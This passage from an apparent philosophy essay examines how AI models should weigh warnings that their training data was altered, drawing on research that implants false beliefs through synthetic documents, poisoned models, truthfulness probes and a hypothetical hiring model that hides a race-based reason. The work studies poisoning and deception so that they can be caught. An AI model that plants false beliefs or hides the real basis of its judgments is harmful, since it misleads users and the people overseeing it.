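Christensen thinks that such warnings should reduce confidence. He imagines being told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and correctly concluding that Ferdinand is not a bull. He then learns that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people almost always get such puzzles wrong without noticing. His confidence should drop sharply, even if he is immune. Otherwise he could argue that the drug can't have affected him because his answer is plainly right, but people affected by the drug would say the same. He has to set aside, or "bracket", his original reasons to some extent, although they prove his answer. Christensen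 admits that he then falls short of an ideal of rationality, because he is less confident in his answer than the logic of the puzzle warrants.

Titelbaum comes close to the opposite view. He starts from the widely held view that it is irrational to believe something while believing that rationality forbids you to believe it, a state called *epistemic akrasia*. Suppose a model's evidence requires it to believe the answer is 1974, but a warning makes it rational to think this belief is forbidden. The model must then either give up a belief its evidence requires or keep it and be akratic. Titelbaum concludes that no such case can arise, so the warning can't make it rational to think the belief is forbidden.

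His conclusion covers fewer warnings than it seems to, because it applies only to truths about rationality that we can know without empirical evidence, such as which conclusions a given body of evidence supports. In a footnote, he accepts that learning that a sample was biased can defeat a conclusion drawn from it. He could therefore agree that a model should lower its credence when it learns that someone planted its documents. He would object if a text persuaded the model that independent, agreeing documents are no evidence at all. Critics find even this limited conclusion too strong. *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) starts from the natural thought that a belief on any subject can be both rational and mistaken.

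A third option is for the model to accept 1974 while believing that its documents don't support it. Lasonen-Aarnio argues in *Enkrasia or evidentialism?* that evidence can mislead about what it supports, just as it can about anything else. The documents may support 1974 while the warning supports the claim that they don't, and someone who follows all her evidence will hold both beliefs. Her fault is a disposition to ignore what look like conclusive reasons, which will usually serve her badly even if it does no harm this time.

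Sophie Horowitz objects that this makes it too easy to explain warnings away. If a model kept its answer every time an evaluator warned it, it could count all those answers as correct and conclude that it was immune to error. This seems a serious problem if the model may use its own answers to check its record, but much less serious if it has to check them against the facts.

Another suggestion, from Miriam Schoenfield, is to separate the best plan to *follow* from the best plan to *make*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pilot, Aisha, who is working out whether she has enough fuel. Her instruments support one of the two answers to degree 0.99, but the thin air at her altitude impairs reasoning so much that pilots doing her calculation get it right only half the time. If pilots followed their evidence perfectly, their average Brier score would be about 0.01, where lower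 is better. But if they plan to do so and are confident of whatever they conclude, they will score about 0.49. They would do better by planning to stay at 0.5, which would give them 0.25.

This seems the most useful way to think about a model whose data someone may have altered. Its documents can support 1974 to degree 0.985, and its developer can still be right to train it to be less confident after a credible warning. In *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, Bradley (2025) defends the more general claim that different answers to the question of how one should respond are true in different contexts.

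### Could ignoring the warning be better?

The case for training models to obey credible warnings assumes that they can't tell which warnings are wrong. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) argues that some AI agents might be able to tell. The process that keeps or drops an agent's conclusions might use an internal signal of whether its reasoning was sound, while the part that evaluates whether those conclusions are justified can't access it.

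Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that have drawn warnings, 900 reached by faulty reasoning and 100 by sound reasoning. The signal is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the faulty ones. Keeping a sound conclusion earns a point, keeping a faulty one loses a point, and giving up either kind scores nothing. The agent assesses itself without access to the signal, using a separate, fallible check.

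| Which conclusions the agent keeps | Sound | Faulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Those with the signal | 95 | 45 | +50 |
| Those with the signal that its self-assessment also approves | 38 | 1 | +37 |

Letting the self-assessment overrule the signal lowers the score by 13 points, even though the self-assessment is correct in 920 of the 1,000 cases. It overrules the signal in only 101 cases, and in 57 of those the reasoning was sound. An agent therefore scores higher if it follows the signal in those 101 cases, even though it keeps conclusions it judges unjustified. Agolli doesn't recommend ignoring the self-assessment, because 44 of the 101 disputed conclusions are faulty, compared with 1 of the 39 that pass it. If checking a conclusion before reporting it deducts 0.2 points, the disputed ones are worth checking.

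The arithmetic is right, but do real models have such a signal? Agolli cites a study by Orgad and colleagues in which a probe separated one model's right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's own assessment scored 0.74. On this scale, Agolli's imagined signal would score 0.95. A yes-or-no signal that scored 0.85, because it was present in 85% of sound cases and 15% of faulty ones, would keep 85 sound conclusions and 135 faulty ones. That loses 50 points, so the agent would do better to give up every conclusion. (A graded signal might still help if the agent used a strict cut-off.)

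Agolli also acknowledges two gaps in the evidence. The studies measure whether answers are correct, not whether the reasoning was sound, and none shows that, after a credible warning, a model uses such a signal when its self-assessment can't. The self-assessment probably has some access to the signal, since *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* suggests that stated confidence keeps some of the signal behind answer probabilities. The conflict disappears if the self-assessment can use enough of the signal, or can learn how often the conclusions the agent keeps are sound.

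Even an accurate signal of sound reasoning may not help against altered data. The model that learned the answer 1974 from three planted documents may have reasoned soundly, so if it followed the signal, it would keep its answer. A signal of truth might do better, but ordinary probes classified most implanted falsehoods as true. Agolli's argument is therefore much stronger for warnings about a model's reasoning than for warnings about its data.

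### Should developers tell a model?

A developer who alters a model's data to plant false beliefs has to decide whether to tell the model. Sam Marks, who worked with Wang on implanting false beliefs with synthetic documents, recommends caution about doing this outside research. He thinks a developer who does it to a widely deployed model should tell the model so, though not necessarily which beliefs are false. He compares this to a virology professor who announces on the first day that the course will include some false information, so that students who try to build a weapon are more likely to fail or get caught. Marks expects that most people wouldn't feel wronged by this or lose much trust in what the professor says about other things.

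How much the model should doubt a particular belief depends on how precise the announcement is. Suppose a model has 10,000 beliefs, 100 of them about virology, and a developer has implanted 20 falsehoods among those 100. If the model learns only that 20 of its 10,000 beliefs are false, it should barely change its credence in any of them. If it learns that all 20 are about virology but can't tell which they are, its credences in those 100 beliefs should average no more than 0.8, and the rest can stay as they were. Its true beliefs about virology lose as much support as the false ones, which may suit a developer who wants the model to be less useful for making weapons.

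The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit is less reassured by the announcement. He argues that pretraining text inevitably contains lies, but fine-tuning is one of the few ways a developer can give a model trusted information. If the developer admits to lying there, the model may come to distrust everything it learns through fine-tuning. The virology student can also check the professor's other claims in a library, whereas a model told that nothing outside virology has been altered may have to rely on the developer, who has just admitted to deceiving it.

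Marks would not extend the same policy to models used only in research, partly because there are fewer copies of them. Kulveit replies that experimenters want their models to think they are deployed. If the presence or absence of an announcement reveals the experiment, the results become harder to trust. If it doesn't, distrust may spread to models that really are deployed, since they can't be sure they aren't in an experiment. Marks concedes that this worries him too.

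An announcement may also have little effect on what a model believes. Marks reports that when his team told a model about the technique and asked it to answer truthfully, it still gave the implanted answers and couldn't say which of its beliefs were implanted. This can be reasonable, since the announcement doesn't identify those beliefs. But if a developer tells the model which subject they concern, the model should become less confident in its beliefs about that subject, and the developer can test whether it does. For this test, the developer should put the announcement in the prompt, because warnings inside training documents did little to weaken plausible false beliefs.

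## Which standard suits which purpose?

A developer who finds a false belief in a model can change the data, the training or neither. The right choice depends partly on whether the model's evidence supported the belief, so she needs the evidence standard as well as the truth standard. These four answers from real models, all discussed earlier, call for different responses:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
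| Supported | ChatGPT searched the web and correctly reported the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Nothing needs repair. | Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted an invented event after training on thousands of convincing synthetic documents. Repair the data. |
| Unsupported | A model trained without text on a biological topic guessed the right answer to a question about it. Don't count on its luck. | A Qwen model accepted that Ed Sheeran won the Olympic 100 metres, although its training documents repeatedly called the story false. Repair the learning. |

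A developer who blames a model for errors in its documents can make the model worse. Suppose the documents support each of 100 claims to degree 0.8, the model believes each one to that degree, and 80 are true. The model's average Brier score is 0.16, where lower is better. If the developer notices the 20 false claims and trains the model to lower its confidence in all 100 to 0.5, the score rises to 0.25. Correcting the documents behind the 20 false claims would have helped without making the model less sure of the other 80.

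A developer can tell a fault in learning from a fault in reasoning by putting the training documents in the prompt. The Qwen model recognised the Sheeran story as false when the documents were in its prompt, so the fault arose in fine-tuning. ChatGPT's earlier denial that anyone had captured Maduro was a fault in reasoning. It treated the lack of any report in its old data as evidence that the capture hadn't happened, and more old data would not have fixed that.

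Some errors require both correcting the training data and making the model harder to mislead. Other models believed documents even with disclaimers attached. If Haiku would have done the same with these documents, removing them from its training data would correct this belief but leave the model just as easy to mislead.

### Relying on an answer

Someone who relies on an answer wants it to be true, but she can't check it against the facts unless she already knows them. She can see how often the model gets similar questions right, so reliability is the most useful standard for her. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) also lean toward reliability in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, which discusses AI agents that gather and produce knowledge with little supervision. They set aside whether such agents have justified beliefs. In a footnote they side with Goldman's reliabilism,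 which holds that a system that reliably tracks truth can produce justified outputs without understanding it.

An agent's good track record can be misleading if the question is unusual or the world has changed. Marchal and colleagues call for agreed thresholds of competence in each field, which an agent would have to meet in tests supervised by experts before it was widely deployed. They also want tests of whether an agent stays accurate as it encounters new information. For example, an agent that learns there is a new pope should also reconsider what it believes about the Catholic Church's positions.

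They rely on track records but also ask that an agent's claims be *falsifiable*, meaning that the agent can set out its evidence, how it weighed conflicting items, and what would overturn its conclusion. A model that said the bridge opened in 1974 could explain that it was relying on three articles, none of which cited an official record. The user might not know the right date, but she could tell that the support was thin and look for the record.

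When agents know more than their evaluators, Marchal and colleagues suggest judging the plausibility, testability and consistency of their reasoning instead of the accuracy of their answers. Consistency is the weakest of these tests. A model that applied one of Krestnikov's false mathematical rules to every problem would be perfectly consistent and always wrong. Testability is better, because even a consistent theory can make a failed prediction if it is false. The reasoning being judged also has to be what produced the answer, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning models write out is often a rationalisation after the fact.

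Agents that are each sensible can still be unreliable as a group. In one scenario from Marchal and colleagues, an agent writing a report on market sentiment finds a fictional story on social media about a company's collapse and reports it as news. Other AI systems then repeat the report. An agent that arrives later sees many sources in agreement, and may reasonably believe them if nothing shows that they share an origin. Marchal and colleagues propose signed records of where each piece of content came from, which would let the later agent count the reports as one source. They concede that these records show who produced a claim but not whether it is true.

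### Finding out what a model believes

Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a company that lets a language model interview job candidates and recommend whom to hire. The model might cite a candidate's experience to justify a recommendation that was actually based on her race. Checking for this requires measuring what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein start with true beliefs because those are the easiest to test.

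Accuracy is a sensible first test of a probe, but a tester who relies on it alone may confuse mistakes with lies. In the poisoned model that called the tiger the fastest animal, the middle layers favoured "cheetah" and only the last layers switched to "tiger". By the truth standard, a probe on the middle layers looks better than one on the last layers. A tester who trusted it would conclude that the model believed the cheetah was fastest and was lying, although the model may have been sincerely wrong.

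To check for this, she needs false claims that the model has good reason to believe, and synthetic documents can provide those reasons. But she shouldn't assume that the model believes whatever its documents support, because the Qwen model believed the Sheeran story even though its documents gave it every reason to reject it. It seems best to start with true claims that are well supported, then add false ones that are also well supported, and check each time whether the probe's reading predicts what the model does.

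### Comparing models trained on different data

Suppose one learning method follows its documents exactly, holding claims at 0.8 when they support them to degree 0.8, while another always hedges and holds the same claims at 0.6. Suppose also that 80% of such claims are true in a good corpus but only 50% in a misleading one. The average Brier scores are:

| Method | Good corpus | Misleading corpus |
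|---|---|---|
| Follows the documents | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Hedges | 0.20 | 0.26 |

If the only models on sale are a hedger trained on the good corpus and a follower trained on the misleading one, a user should judge them by truth and buy the hedger, since she doesn't care why it is more accurate. But a researcher would be wrong to conclude from the same two scores that hedging is the better way to learn, because the best combination is a follower trained on the good corpus. To see this, she has to train both kinds of model on the same data.

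The evidence standard would mislead the user. It gives the model that follows its training data full marks on both corpora, although its answers are far worse on one. A model that had read almost nothing could also get full marks by being suitably unsure about everything.

When developers keep their training data secret, outsiders can't train both methods on the same corpus, but they can give the finished models the same invented evidence in a prompt, as Filbry and colleagues did with imaginary proteins. That is a fair comparison of how the models reason, but it doesn't measure how well they learned from their training data.

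### Falsehoods a model could have avoided

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard based on what a model could have known, which falls between judging it by the facts and judging it by the evidence it happened to have. It calls a system *honest* if the system asserts only what it believes, and *truthful* if the system mostly avoids stating falsehoods, whatever it believes. The paper favors enforcing truthfulness, partly because developers could satisfy a rule of honesty by making a system believe convenient falsehoods. Synthetic document finetuning has since made this practical, at least for plausible claims.

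No system can avoid every falsehood, so Evans and colleagues would penalise only *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Evaluators would judge the likelihood of falsehood using everything known by the time of the evaluation, but negligence using only what was available when the system made the statement, including anything it could easily have looked up. They would also compare the system with what AI in general could do at the time, so that a company couldn't escape blame by deploying a weak model.

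In one version of the test, the evaluators and a group of benchmark AI systems each rate how likely a statement is to be true. The statement is negligent if both ratings are below a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, evaluators who have found the official record might rate "The bridge opened in 1974" at 0.01. If the benchmark systems have only the three mistaken documents and rate it 0.9, the statement is not negligent. If they also have a search tool, as the model did, and rate it 0.02, the statement is negligent. Statements of probability are an exception. A model that put the chance of 1974 at 0.7 would not be negligent, because 0.7 is closer to the evaluators' 0.01 than the benchmark's 0.9 is.

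A simpler version compares the statement with similar systems' answers in the same situation. ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture does badly on this test, since Claude and Google's chatbot handled the same question properly. But the comparison can't detect an error that every system makes. Evans and colleagues raise this worry about systems with the same incentives, and overlapping training data could have the same effect. If every chatbot were trained on the same three documents, all would answer 1974 and none would count as negligent by this test, even if a quick search would have corrected the error.

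Later work has used the idea of truthfulness in *Truthful AI* more than its test for negligence. Marchal and colleagues draw on the paper for their account of truthfulness as a virtue and for the suggestion to judge reasoning where people can't judge answers. But they don't use the negligence test, and in 2026 they still leave it to the public to decide how much factual error is unacceptable in fields such as medicine and law.

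### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, announced a version organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. That is closer to what Evans and colleagues call honesty than to what they call truthfulness. A model that believed the answer was 1974 could meet this standard by giving that answer and admitting some doubt.

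An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, as Mowshowitz describes it in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, included rules to avoid factual errors and to express uncertainty. The rule about errors ranked higher. A user had to override it explicitly, whereas expressing uncertainty was a default that could give way to context. This ranking makes some sense, because people learn to skip the qualifications when a model qualifies everything. Evans and colleagues similarly compare constant caveats to terms of service that customers ignore. But the ranking is risky when a model's training data contains mistakes, because the model can't avoid an error it has no sign of and can only warn users that it might be wrong.

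Another rule separates what a model believes from how it acts. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an instruction that models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. A model could therefore reasonably have a credence of 0.64 that its situation is artificial, as in the earlier calculation about Gemini, and still have to act as if it were real. This seems wise, because ignoring real side effects could do serious harm, while taking them seriously in a test usually does little harm.

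Mowshowitz contrasts the rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. Marchal and colleagues also discuss virtues, including humility about the limits of one's knowledge and a readiness to revise beliefs. Such virtues suit the evidence standard because a model can have them and still be wrong. But virtues, like rules, are aims that a model may not meet. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

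### Who answers for a reasonable mistake?

A developer could abuse the evidence standard. Evans and colleagues imagine an AI system that sells hats and claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. If the seller had trained the system on brochures that made the same claim, the system would believe what it says, and its evidence would support it. The evidence standard would excuse the claim, so a seller could get any profitable falsehood excused by first writing training data to support it.

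The reply is that the data excuses only the system, and whoever chose the data becomes responsible. Evans and colleagues divide responsibility in much this way. They think no penalty is appropriate if an outside source misled the system and there was good reason to trust that source. But if the developer or operator supplied the misleading information, they would treat the falsehood as that party's failure. Likewise, a seller who withheld laboratory results on the hats from the system would be as responsible as if the system had knowingly lied.

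This answers the objection for the hat seller, who wrote the brochures. It is harder to apply to a developer who collected trillions of tokens from the web and never saw the three documents about the bridge, which a stranger may even have planted. We can fairly expect developers to take care in proportion to the harm an error could do. A developer selling a medical chatbot should check its answers about vaccines against trusted sources, because a model can score normally on benchmarks even when someone has poisoned its training data on a few subjects. Marchal and colleagues suggest that libraries and universities maintain protected collections of vetted knowledge, which would make such checks easier.

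A developer who excuses an error by saying that the training data supported it also needs to prove this, because outsiders usually can't see the data. If the developer won't show the relevant documents to an independent evaluator, the evaluator has no reason to accept the excuse and can fall back on comparing the answer with those of other systems.

Responsibility can also change while the model stays the same. When the chatbot tells the first user that the bridge opened in 1974, perhaps nobody has been careless. Once she sends the developer the official record, the developer has evidence that the model lacks. If the chatbot still gives the wrong year months later, its credence may fit its training data as well as before, but the developer no longer has an excuse for the error.
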